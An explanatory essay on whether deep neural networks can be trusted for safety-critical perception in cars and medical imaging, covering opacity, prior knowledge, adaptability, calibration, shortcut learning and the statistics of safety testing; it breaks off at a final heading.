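# Can deep neural networks be trusted in safety-critical perception? Opacity, prior knowledge and adaptability

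## How a deep network classifies, and the three limits in question

A deep neural network is a function with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer fits to examples. In 2012 a network called AlexNet did far better than earlier methods at naming the objects in a standard set of photographs. Engineers now commonly use such networks to classify what cameras, lidars (scanners that measure distance with laser light) and medical scanners record. Carmakers use them to find pedestrians and stop signs, and hospitals use them to flag suspected disease on X-rays. Both uses are safety-critical. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses that term for systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment.

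Critics raise three complaints about deep networks in safety-critical perception. The first is opacity, meaning that nobody can tell from a network's weights why it gave a particular answer. The second is that engineers find it hard to build in prior knowledge, such as the laws of perspective or the anatomy of the chest. The third is limited adaptability, meaning that a network that does one job well may need a lot of work before it can do a slightly different one. How much these limits matter for safety depends on how the whole system turns sensor input into action, such as a camera image into a decision to brake.

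### From pixels to a decision

A colour image from a car's front camera might be 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The computer stores it as about 6.2 million numbers, three for each pixel. In a typical design, the first layer computes weighted sums over small patches of these numbers and sets negative results to zero. It applies the same few weights across the image, so an edge produces the same response wherever it lies. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on, often for dozens of layers. Designers choose the number and arrangement of the layers, but training determines which patterns each layer responds to.

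The last layer produces one score for each class. Suppose an upright shape at the kerb gets a score of 2 for "post", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist". A formula called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.665 for "post", 0.245 for "pedestrian" and 0.090 for "cyclist". A driving network repeats this for many candidate boxes in the image, or for every pixel.

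The same network output can lead to opposite actions, depending on the car's decision rule. If the car acts on the largest number, it treats the shape as a post and drives on. A more careful rule also accounts for how harmful each mistake would be. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is twenty times as bad as braking for a post, braking has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048. Here the chance is 0.245, far above that threshold, so the car brakes.

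That calculation treats 0.245 as a real probability, but softmax does not guarantee that it is one. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the formula assumes a fixed set of classes, while anything can appear on a road. Softmax would also give a mattress in the lane three numbers that add up to one.

### Training, and why the examples become the specification

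To set the weights, developers collect images, have people label them with the right answers, and define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For classification the usual loss on one image is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class, as Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, explain. If the label on the shape at the kerb is "post", the loss is $-\ln 0.665 \approx 0.41$. If the label is "pedestrian", it is $-\ln 0.245 \approx 1.41$. Training looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss over all $N$ labelled examples small:

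$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f_w$ the network. The computer works out in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, changes all of them slightly, and repeats this many times.

Even zero loss on the training images does not guarantee that the network will classify new ones correctly, as the National Academies committee notes. The standard loss also does not account for how dangerous each error is, unless engineers add weights for this. Mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, to use an example from Abrecht and colleagues.

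Ordinary safety engineering starts from a written requirement and checks the product against it. Nobody has managed to write such a requirement for perception. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates the problem with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Looking up "person" leads to "human", and further definitions never reach anything that can be checked against pixels. The paper concludes that the dataset has to count as part of the specification.

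In practice, the people who label images decide what each label means, and they do not always agree. Interviewees in *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of labelling for driving systems, were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. An interviewee in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) said the guidelines never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so labels differed.

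### Shortcuts, distribution shift and calibration

A set of examples usually fits more than one rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape. Location was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label describes. Tests on pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed the problem, because classifying by location or by shape gives the same answers there.

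Medical images contain shortcuts of the same kind. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so a drain on an X-ray predicts the diagnosis, but only in patients who have already been diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) cites an earlier test in which a network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (The score is the chance that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) The paper's own test of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, though some of its drain labels were wrong. The size of the effect varies, but where it is large, the network performs much worse on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

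Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it meets in use. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) gives the example of a network trained on European-looking cities and used in Asia. Moving the camera or changing its lens is also enough to cause a shift.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, measured how much the background alone can affect object detection. They cut objects out of everyday photographs, placed them on other natural backgrounds and ran five current detectors. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell. This shows that recognition of an unchanged object can depend heavily on its surroundings. The figures are not estimates of performance on a road, because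 pasted images also look odd in other ways.

Engineers limit shift by declaring an operational domain, which specifies the roads, places, weather and hours in which a system is meant to work. Interviewees in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described how the domain drives decisions about what data to collect. But a description in words doesn't determine the exact pixels a network will receive, so the inputs can shift while the system stays within its domain. When electric scooters appeared in cities, many datasets had no class for them, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network trained on such data to label the rider a pedestrian.

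A network that fails on unfamiliar input would do less harm if its confidence fell at the same time. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the network is right: of all predictions made at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A common measure sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

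where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), an early network called LeNet came out well calibrated, while the more accurate ResNet was far too confident.

That finding is still repeated as a general truth about deep networks, but it is out of date. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found newer networks underconfident on familiar web photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094. The simplest correction, dividing all scores by one fitted number before softmax, cut this to 0.016 without changing which class came top. Under severe image corruption, though, the same correction made another network, EVA, worse calibrated. The results for web photographs also did not carry over well to four sets of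 medical images. Calibration measured on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of calibration on unfamiliar data, where a car or a doctor would most need it.

### The three limits

*Opacity* means that people cannot tell from a network's weights why it gave an output. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) show a simulated street where a detector found three of four vehicles, but only one after they masked the road surface. The detector evidently relied on the road, and they learned this by altering the image because they could not read it from the weights. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked at several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there to make its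 predictions.

*Prior knowledge* is what people know about a task before training starts. People know that pedestrians stand on the ground, yet *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists confident detections of pedestrians floating in mid-air among the known faults of driving networks. Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull, labelled with lung diseases, in a public collection of chest X-rays. Anyone who knows anatomy would discard it, but training on it would push a network's weights towards finding lung disease in a skull. Designers do build in some knowledge, so the complaint that networks lack it is sometimes overstated. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same weights all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons.

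*Adaptability* concerns retargeting, which means making a trained network work for a new class, place, rule or trade-off between errors. Some of these changes are much harder than others. A clinic that wants fewer missed tumours, and accepts more false alarms, can lower the threshold at which the system raises a flag, provided the system is calibrated well enough for the threshold to be meaningful. A carmaker that wants to separate scooter riders from pedestrians needs a new output and labelled pictures of scooter riders, and must then check whether the retrained network still detects everything it detected before.

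Engineers have drawn up similar lists of network weaknesses. Sämann and colleagues, who work for the car-parts maker Valeo and for Volkswagen, name five: lack of generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Lack of explainability is the same as opacity. Missing prior knowledge shows up as a lack of plausibility, meaning physically impossible positions, shapes and sizes. Generalization is closest to adaptability, but it describes how a network copes with changed data without retraining, whereas retargeting deliberately changes the network's purpose. Robustness (to dirt on the lens or images altered to fool the network) and efficiency (computing time and memory) lie mostly outside the three limits.

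Other engineers list the limits differently. Schwalbe, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, also name generalization and interpretability but add malicious inputs, and Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen concerns. Pavlitska and colleagues reuse the five-part list while noting that the field has no common one. They also make a judgement central to much of the dispute, that lack of explainability is hazardous only indirectly, because it makes other faults harder to find and trace.

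### The network and the system around it

The network is one part of a perception system, which combines the network's outputs with those of other sensors, tracks objects from one frame to the next, and may compare the result with a map. The system can also apply knowledge that the network lacks, for example by rejecting any detected pedestrian whose feet appear well above the road. The perception system is itself part of a vehicle, along with route planning, brakes and sometimes a driver. In a clinic, the network is used alongside the scanner, the patient's records, further tests and the doctor who reads the result.

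Sämann and colleagues distinguish an error, a measurable malfunction of the network, from a failure of the whole system. Many errors never become failures. Willers and colleagues observe that a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away has almost certainly put nobody at risk. Common accuracy measures nevertheless count that pedestrian the same as one directly in front of the car. The surrounding system can also add risk, for example when a driver or doctor who is supposed to catch errors loses track of the situation or acts wrongly.

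### What each kind of evidence can settle

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, which no amount of testing can do. But guarantees about errors on new images generally require those images to come from the same distribution as the training images, and the National Academies committee notes that the conditions for such guarantees do not hold in practice.

Experiments on models can isolate a cause, for example by changing an image's background while keeping the object the same. They are poor at predicting how often harm will follow, because a test set measures errors per image, while safety engineers count failures per hour. Converting between the two requires knowing the driving conditions, such as how often a car meets an obstacle. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* illustrates this with a car that misses one in a thousand obstacles. If it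 meets an obstacle every minute in town, it has 0.06 failures an hour. If it meets one every hour in the country, it has 0.001.

Randomised studies with doctors and patients can show whether people do better with a network than without it, taking into account any tendency to trust it too much. They seldom show why the network made mistakes, and their results are specific to the staff, patients and software version in the trial.

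Service records show how much harm a system has caused in use, so they are the most direct evidence about the system as a whole. A good record is enough to refute the claim that a system containing an opaque network can never be safe. However, it does not show how much of that safety is due to the network rather than to the maps or the choice of easy routes. Rare harms also take a very long time to appear in the record, and a good record in one city or hospital does not guarantee the same in another. An accident investigation can sometimes separate the network's contribution from the others, because investigators reconstruct the event in enough detail to distinguish a missed detection from a planning fault, but one event cannot show how often such failures happen.

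The judgement of engineers and regulators is weaker evidence about how a network behaves than any of these, but deploying one still requires it. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate. That level differs between uses, and engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle it through debate.

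## The case against deep networks and the replies

By 2018, critics had already complained about deep networks' poor transparency, poor use of prior knowledge and limited transfer to new tasks. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), by the psychologist Gary Marcus, includes all three in a list of ten problems with the method. It also lists the need for large amounts of data and an inability to tell causes from correlations.

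Marcus argued against the hope that deep learning alone would produce general intelligence. He called it a valuable tool for perceptual classification where data are plentiful, which is roughly the job it does in a car or a scanner. His paper therefore doesn't itself make a case against using networks for perception, though it contains most of the points such a case would need.

In a 1997 experiment, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks copied some even numbers that weren't in the training set, but they failed on every odd number, for example turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). Every training example ended in 0, so training never rewarded a 1 in the last place. Adding more layers didn't help. Marcus saw many of his ten problems as versions of this one, in which networks do well close to their training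 examples and fail further away.

Applied to safety-critical perception, the argument would go like this:

1. A deep network is dependable only on inputs that resemble its training examples.
2. Roads and hospitals keep producing inputs that don't.
3. Where lives are at stake, a system has to be dependable on those inputs too.
4. So nobody should trust a deep network alone with such a task.

Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, extended Marcus's points in this direction, but not always well. He wrote that nobody would want to cross a street full of cars if each had a 0.87 probability of braking. But 0.87 would be the network's score for "pedestrian", and a car with a cautious braking rule would brake every time it got that score.

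A better reply is that the argument relies too heavily on an imprecise notion of resemblance. The number 15 looks quite similar to the training examples until someone points out its last digit, and then it looks very different. Nobody has a measure of resemblance that reliably identifies, in advance, which new street scenes a network will get wrong. The argument gives good grounds for expecting failures on unfamiliar inputs, but it provides no way to estimate how common they will be or how many of them the rest of the car would catch.

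### Opacity and the case for interpretable models

Marcus was undecided about how much opacity matters. He thought it might not matter in a robust, self-contained system, but could be a serious obstacle to debugging when a network is one component of a larger system, as it is in a car.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes a much firmer line in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that decisions such as bail and diagnosis call for interpretable models, which are built so that a person can follow their actual computation. She mainly criticizes post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has made a decision.

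Rudin argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it would be a copy of the model and nobody would need the original. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image said to have mattered, also leave out how the network used those parts. Rudin shows a photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

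*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that such explanations only approximate the model, but argues that they can still help doctors understand a system and make doctor and system more accurate together. That empirical claim is reasonable to test, but it does little to address Rudin's worry about the individual patient for whom the approximation is wrong.

Rudin calls the belief in a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. If she is right, giving up opaque models need not mean losing much accuracy. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed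 by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting those faults.

These examples use tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of arrests, but a single pixel has no comparable meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision. Her interpretable image classifier is a deep network with an added layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

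She also offers a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Take all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, which she calls the Rashomon set:

$$\mathcal{S}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{R}(f) \le \hat{R}(f^{*}) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all models under consideration, $\hat{R}$ is a model's average error on the data, $f^{*}$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance. If the set of models with error within $\epsilon$ of the best model's is large and varied, it probably includes one simple enough for a person to follow. Rudin suspects that this set is often large, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. That was not true for photographs in 2012, when AlexNet clearly beat the earlier methods. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for an interpretable bail score,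 but a much weaker reason to expect an interpretable pedestrian detector.

This affects what regulators could reasonably demand. Rudin considers a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of her proposal, in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It acknowledges that hardly anyone could deploy an opaque model for such decisions under that rule. That seems right, since nobody can search every possible model, and for perception the stricter rule would amount to a ban on opaque models.

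### What people want from an explanation

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people who demand interpretability rarely say what they mean by it. They might mean that a person can work through the whole computation in a reasonable time, that every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning, or that training provably settles on a single solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a compact neural network can be easier to work through than an enormous list of rules.

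Tsimenidis objected that neural networks fail every definition of interpretability. He is right about all three of those meanings for networks large enough to find pedestrians. But Lipton also counts post-hoc explanation as a kind of interpretability, and he thinks deep networks have some advantages over simpler models in that respect.

Lipton argues that if trusting a model only means expecting it to perform well, evidence of accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. He suggests that people also ask for interpretability when the test doesn't match the real task. He cites a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely wait would have taken away the treatment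 that lowered their risk.

A doctor who could read that model might well spot the problem. Defenders of opaque models reply that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake was to use it for a different decision. A trial of that decision could have exposed the mistake without anyone reading the model.

Defenders of deep networks add that doctors have always relied on treatments they couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, results justify a treatment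 whether or not anyone can explain them, and patients will suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to provide it. This is a fair point about medicine, since patients don't benefit from a system their doctors refuse to use. The argument is much weaker for driverless cars, because nobody consults the network's reasons in the half second before braking. Explanations of a car's decisions are mainly useful to engineers, before release and after an accident.

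A 2025 review led by Blackman found a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. If the same distinction holds outside medicine, an opaque network is harder to defend in a driverless car than in a tool that flags scans for a radiologist.

### Whether a good record justifies trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the most developed account of how people could have good reason to believe an opaque system. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose an opaque program calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor doesn't need to follow the calculation, but does need evidence that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

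- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether results survive changes to the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace this evidence. If a doctor doubts an opaque program, an engineer can supply a second program that shows how the first one works. But then the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations, which Rudin rejects too. It doesn't apply to her three-rule list, because the doctor or judge can read the rules without a second program. Durán and Jongsma are not quite consistent. They say their account doesn't require transparency, yet they later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

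The harder problem is whether past reliability says anything about new cases. An overall error rate is an average over different kinds of case:

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_{g} \pi_g \, e_g$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of cases of kind $g$ and $e_g$ is the network's error rate on them. Suppose a network misses one in 1,000 people on foot and one in five people on scooters. If scooter riders make up 1% of the people it meets, it misses about 0.3% of people overall. If their share rises to 10%, it misses about 2.1%, seven times as many, although nothing about the network has changed. The old record can still be useful here if someone has kept separate figures for scooter riders. For a kind of case that never came up before, there is no figure at all.

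Drugs have a similar problem, since patients in a clinic often differ from patients in a trial. But networks can also be affected by changes in equipment, such as a new scanner, that don't alter how a drug works. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies from place to place. They cite Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, which differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

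Being able to read a model would be most valuable here. An engineer who could see how the pneumonia classifier used the metal token on scans would have known that its good record might not carry over to a new hospital. Defenders of opaque models can answer that a trial at the new hospital would have revealed the same thing, as would testing the network on scans with the token removed. Both would work, but the second test requires somebody to think of removing the token. Someone reading a model must likewise recognise that what they see is a fault. Rudin mentions a similar X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin says an interpretable or even an explained model would have exposed this, though the researchers noticed it anyway.

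So a good record is a strong reason to trust a network on more cases of the same kinds, in the same proportions. For any other mix of cases, the record needs support from new tests, knowledge of how the network works, or both.

Being justified in believing a prediction does not settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of blood infection in a premature baby. Doctors could accept its prediction and still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between believing and acting in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling, but still see reasons for fear.

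### Frostbite and the argument about prior knowledge

The best-known argument about knowledge and adaptability uses Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and cold water. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared how people and a deep network learn the game. The network, DQN, was built by the AI company DeepMind and had reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games.

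| Player | Experience of Frostbite | Score, as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | about 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | about 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | about 46% |
| Improved DQN | full training | 83% |

A later version reached 96%, but two of the paper's authors matched the professional's average within 20 minutes of play after watching an expert for two minutes.

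The second part of the argument is that someone who can play Frostbite can immediately pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, catching as many fish as possible, or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would need retraining for each one. Lake and colleagues conclude that people learn a model of the game that they can use for any goal, whereas DQN learns only which buttons to press for the goal it was trained on.

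A reviewer objected that the comparison between people and deep networks is unfair, because people already know about ice, bears and video games. Lake and colleagues agreed, and say this supports their argument that people learn quickly because they never start from nothing, so machines need rich prior knowledge too.

The argument about goals is weaker when applied to perception. In Frostbite, DQN turns the screen directly into values for each action under one goal, so a new goal upsets everything it has learned. A classifier in a car has no built-in goal of this kind, so a carmaker can change the braking rule without altering the network. For the classifier, the closest equivalent to a new goal is a new class, such as scooter riders.

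Sensitivity to appearance carries over more directly to safety-critical perception. Lake and colleagues expected that changing the colour of objects would ruin DQN's play. They didn't test this, but Marcus cites an experiment in which a successor to DQN failed at the game Breakout after researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

### Learned knowledge and the bitter lesson

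In DeepMind's reply, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) agreed that intelligent behaviour needs rich internal models and prior knowledge. But they disagreed about where the knowledge should come from, and wanted machines to learn as much of it as possible.

Botvinick and colleagues' main reason was that engineers can't write down everything a system needs to know. Lake's group had built a program that learns a new handwritten character from one example, but the designers had told it in advance that characters consist of pen strokes. Botvinick and colleagues doubted that anyone could do the same for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They pointed to a deep network that could also produce new versions of a character after seeing it once, and that worked on faces without any change. Lake's group had objected that this network needed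 extensive training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the Lake group's program also depended on prior training, because its designers had drawn on their own experience.

They also said that pretraining could be combined with very general built-in assumptions. Their example was the convolutional network, which Marcus names as one of the few exceptions to his complaint about prior knowledge. Both sides therefore accept that some built-in knowledge works, but they disagree about how specific it should be.

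Botvinick and colleagues concede that hand-built models are more feasible where a mature science already exists, such as physics. Perspective and human anatomy are also well understood, and traffic rules are already written down, so driving and radiology are much more promising places to build in knowledge than ice skating.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued the opposing case from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had won by a large margin, which he attributed to the falling cost of computing. Within one project, building in human knowledge can look like the only way to improve a system, but over a longer time much more computation becomes available. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where systems built on human knowledge did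 well at first, then stalled, and then lost to larger-scale search and learning.

Sutton's lesson has held up well as a forecast about research. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* returns to the chess example, in which brute-force search on special hardware beat programs full of expert knowledge. The lesson is less useful as advice to a carmaker, who has to decide whether this year's system is safe, because Sutton was comparing research strategies over decades. Losing a game of chess while waiting for more computation also harms no one, and cheaper computing doesn't make rare road events common in the data. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprinted Sutton's essay and asked within what range of problems the lesson holds.

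### Predictions that have failed

Several of the critics' claims about AI have turned out to be wrong. For example, Chollet (2017) said in *The limitations of deep learning, and its future* that nobody could train a deep learning model to generate code from product descriptions, even with millions of descriptions paired with code written by engineers, but deep networks now do this routinely.

Marcus said that deep learning might be "approaching a wall". He wrote that it had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models, which are deep networks trained on text, now answer such questions easily. He also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a spoken or written definition. His example was the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21, which a language model can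 use correctly after one sentence of explanation. Most of his ten headings include the words "thus far", so some of this progress doesn't contradict him. But he also thought that common-sense reasoning needed entirely different tools alongside deep learning, and scaled-up networks have got much further than that view suggested.

Tsimenidis wrote in 2020 that self-driving cars were no nearer to full autonomy in cities. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several cities.

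These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust any claim that deep networks will never do something. They are weaker evidence about safety-critical perception, because they show what networks can do, not how rarely networks fail. The older complaint that networks handle unfamiliar inputs poorly has also held up better than the claims about language. Current object detectors miss far more objects when researchers change only the background.

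### What each side should expect to see

The arguments lead to different expectations, which experiments and service records can check.

| | Critics should expect | Defenders should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Interpretable models match ordinary networks on images, and people who can read them catch faults that tests missed | Interpretable models lose accuracy on images, or testing finds the same faults without them |
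| Prior knowledge | Building in geometry or anatomy reduces errors, and the benefit remains as data and networks grow | The benefit is largest with little data and fades with scale |
| Adaptability | A new class or city needs a lot of new data, and retraining damages old abilities | A network with broad earlier training needs only a few examples |

Pavlitska and colleagues, writing in 2026 about driving, restate the critics' position by dividing the limits of networks into those that come from "nature" and those that come from "nurture". They class poor labels and biased data as nurture, and developers can often fix these with better data or training. They class the lack of causal reasoning as nature, and consider it built into the structure of networks and harder to remove. If Sutton is right about scale, the nurture limits should shrink steadily, and some limits that now seem to come from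 nature will turn out to come from nurture.

Some results could support both sides. For example, built-in knowledge might not change average accuracy on a large test set but still prevent a few dangerous errors, such as overlooking a person in an unusual position. Sutton's lesson is mostly about average performance, while a safety engineer cares more about those few errors. An experiment that reports only the average therefore can't settle the dispute.

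## What proofs and calculations show about testing, redundancy and explanation

People who build networks usually report average accuracy, while safety engineers set a limit on how often a system may fail. The National Academies committee writes that the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and that a safety-critical system commonly needs an error rate of $10^{-9}$. The committee rightly concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, but the comparison is a poor argument for that conclusion.

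*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reports the 97.0% as top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes out of 1,000. The network's first choice was right for only 84.3% of images. Later networks have passed 90% on the first choice.

The two numbers also have different units. ImageNet accuracy is measured per photograph. The committee gives no unit for $10^{-9}$, but in aviation, where the figure is most familiar, it is a limit on catastrophic failures per hour of flight. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of 3% would mean 3,240 errors an hour. Most of them would harm nobody, so the two numbers can't be compared without knowing how often an error causes a crash.

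In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers mostly look at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. An engineer who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

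$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a network finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test, then under what statisticians call the rule of three, the engineer can claim only that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

For a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures an hour, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. One car driving day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 100,000 cars would need nearly three and a half years. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

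Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Yet Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to RAND, Kalra and Paddock's research organisation, so they cover 275 million miles in under an hour. A large fleet in service could therefore quickly cover a distance that is impractical for a test programme.

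The aviation target is also much stricter than the death rate from human driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ an hour. That is some 330 times the aviation target of $10^{-9}$, so a car a hundred times safer than a human driver would still miss it.

Showing that self-driving cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes much more driving than showing that they are no worse. RAND estimates that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement with 95% confidence. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 54.5 deaths, and cars that were 20% safer in about 43.6. A count of 43.6 has a standard deviation of about 6.6 from chance alone. The margin for 95% confidence is 1.645 times that, or about 10.9 deaths, which matches the difference between the two counts.

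*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate, and similar ones from Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This is true, but the error is small for 43 deaths, where the exact upper limit is about 55 and the Gaussian one about 54. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which uses the binomial distribution, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

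A more serious problem is the assumption that nothing changes while the miles are being driven. Carmakers update their software, and roads change too. Strictly speaking, a company that retrains its network to recognise scooter riders has a new network that has driven no miles, and it loses the evidence gathered with the old one.

### What an engineer must already believe

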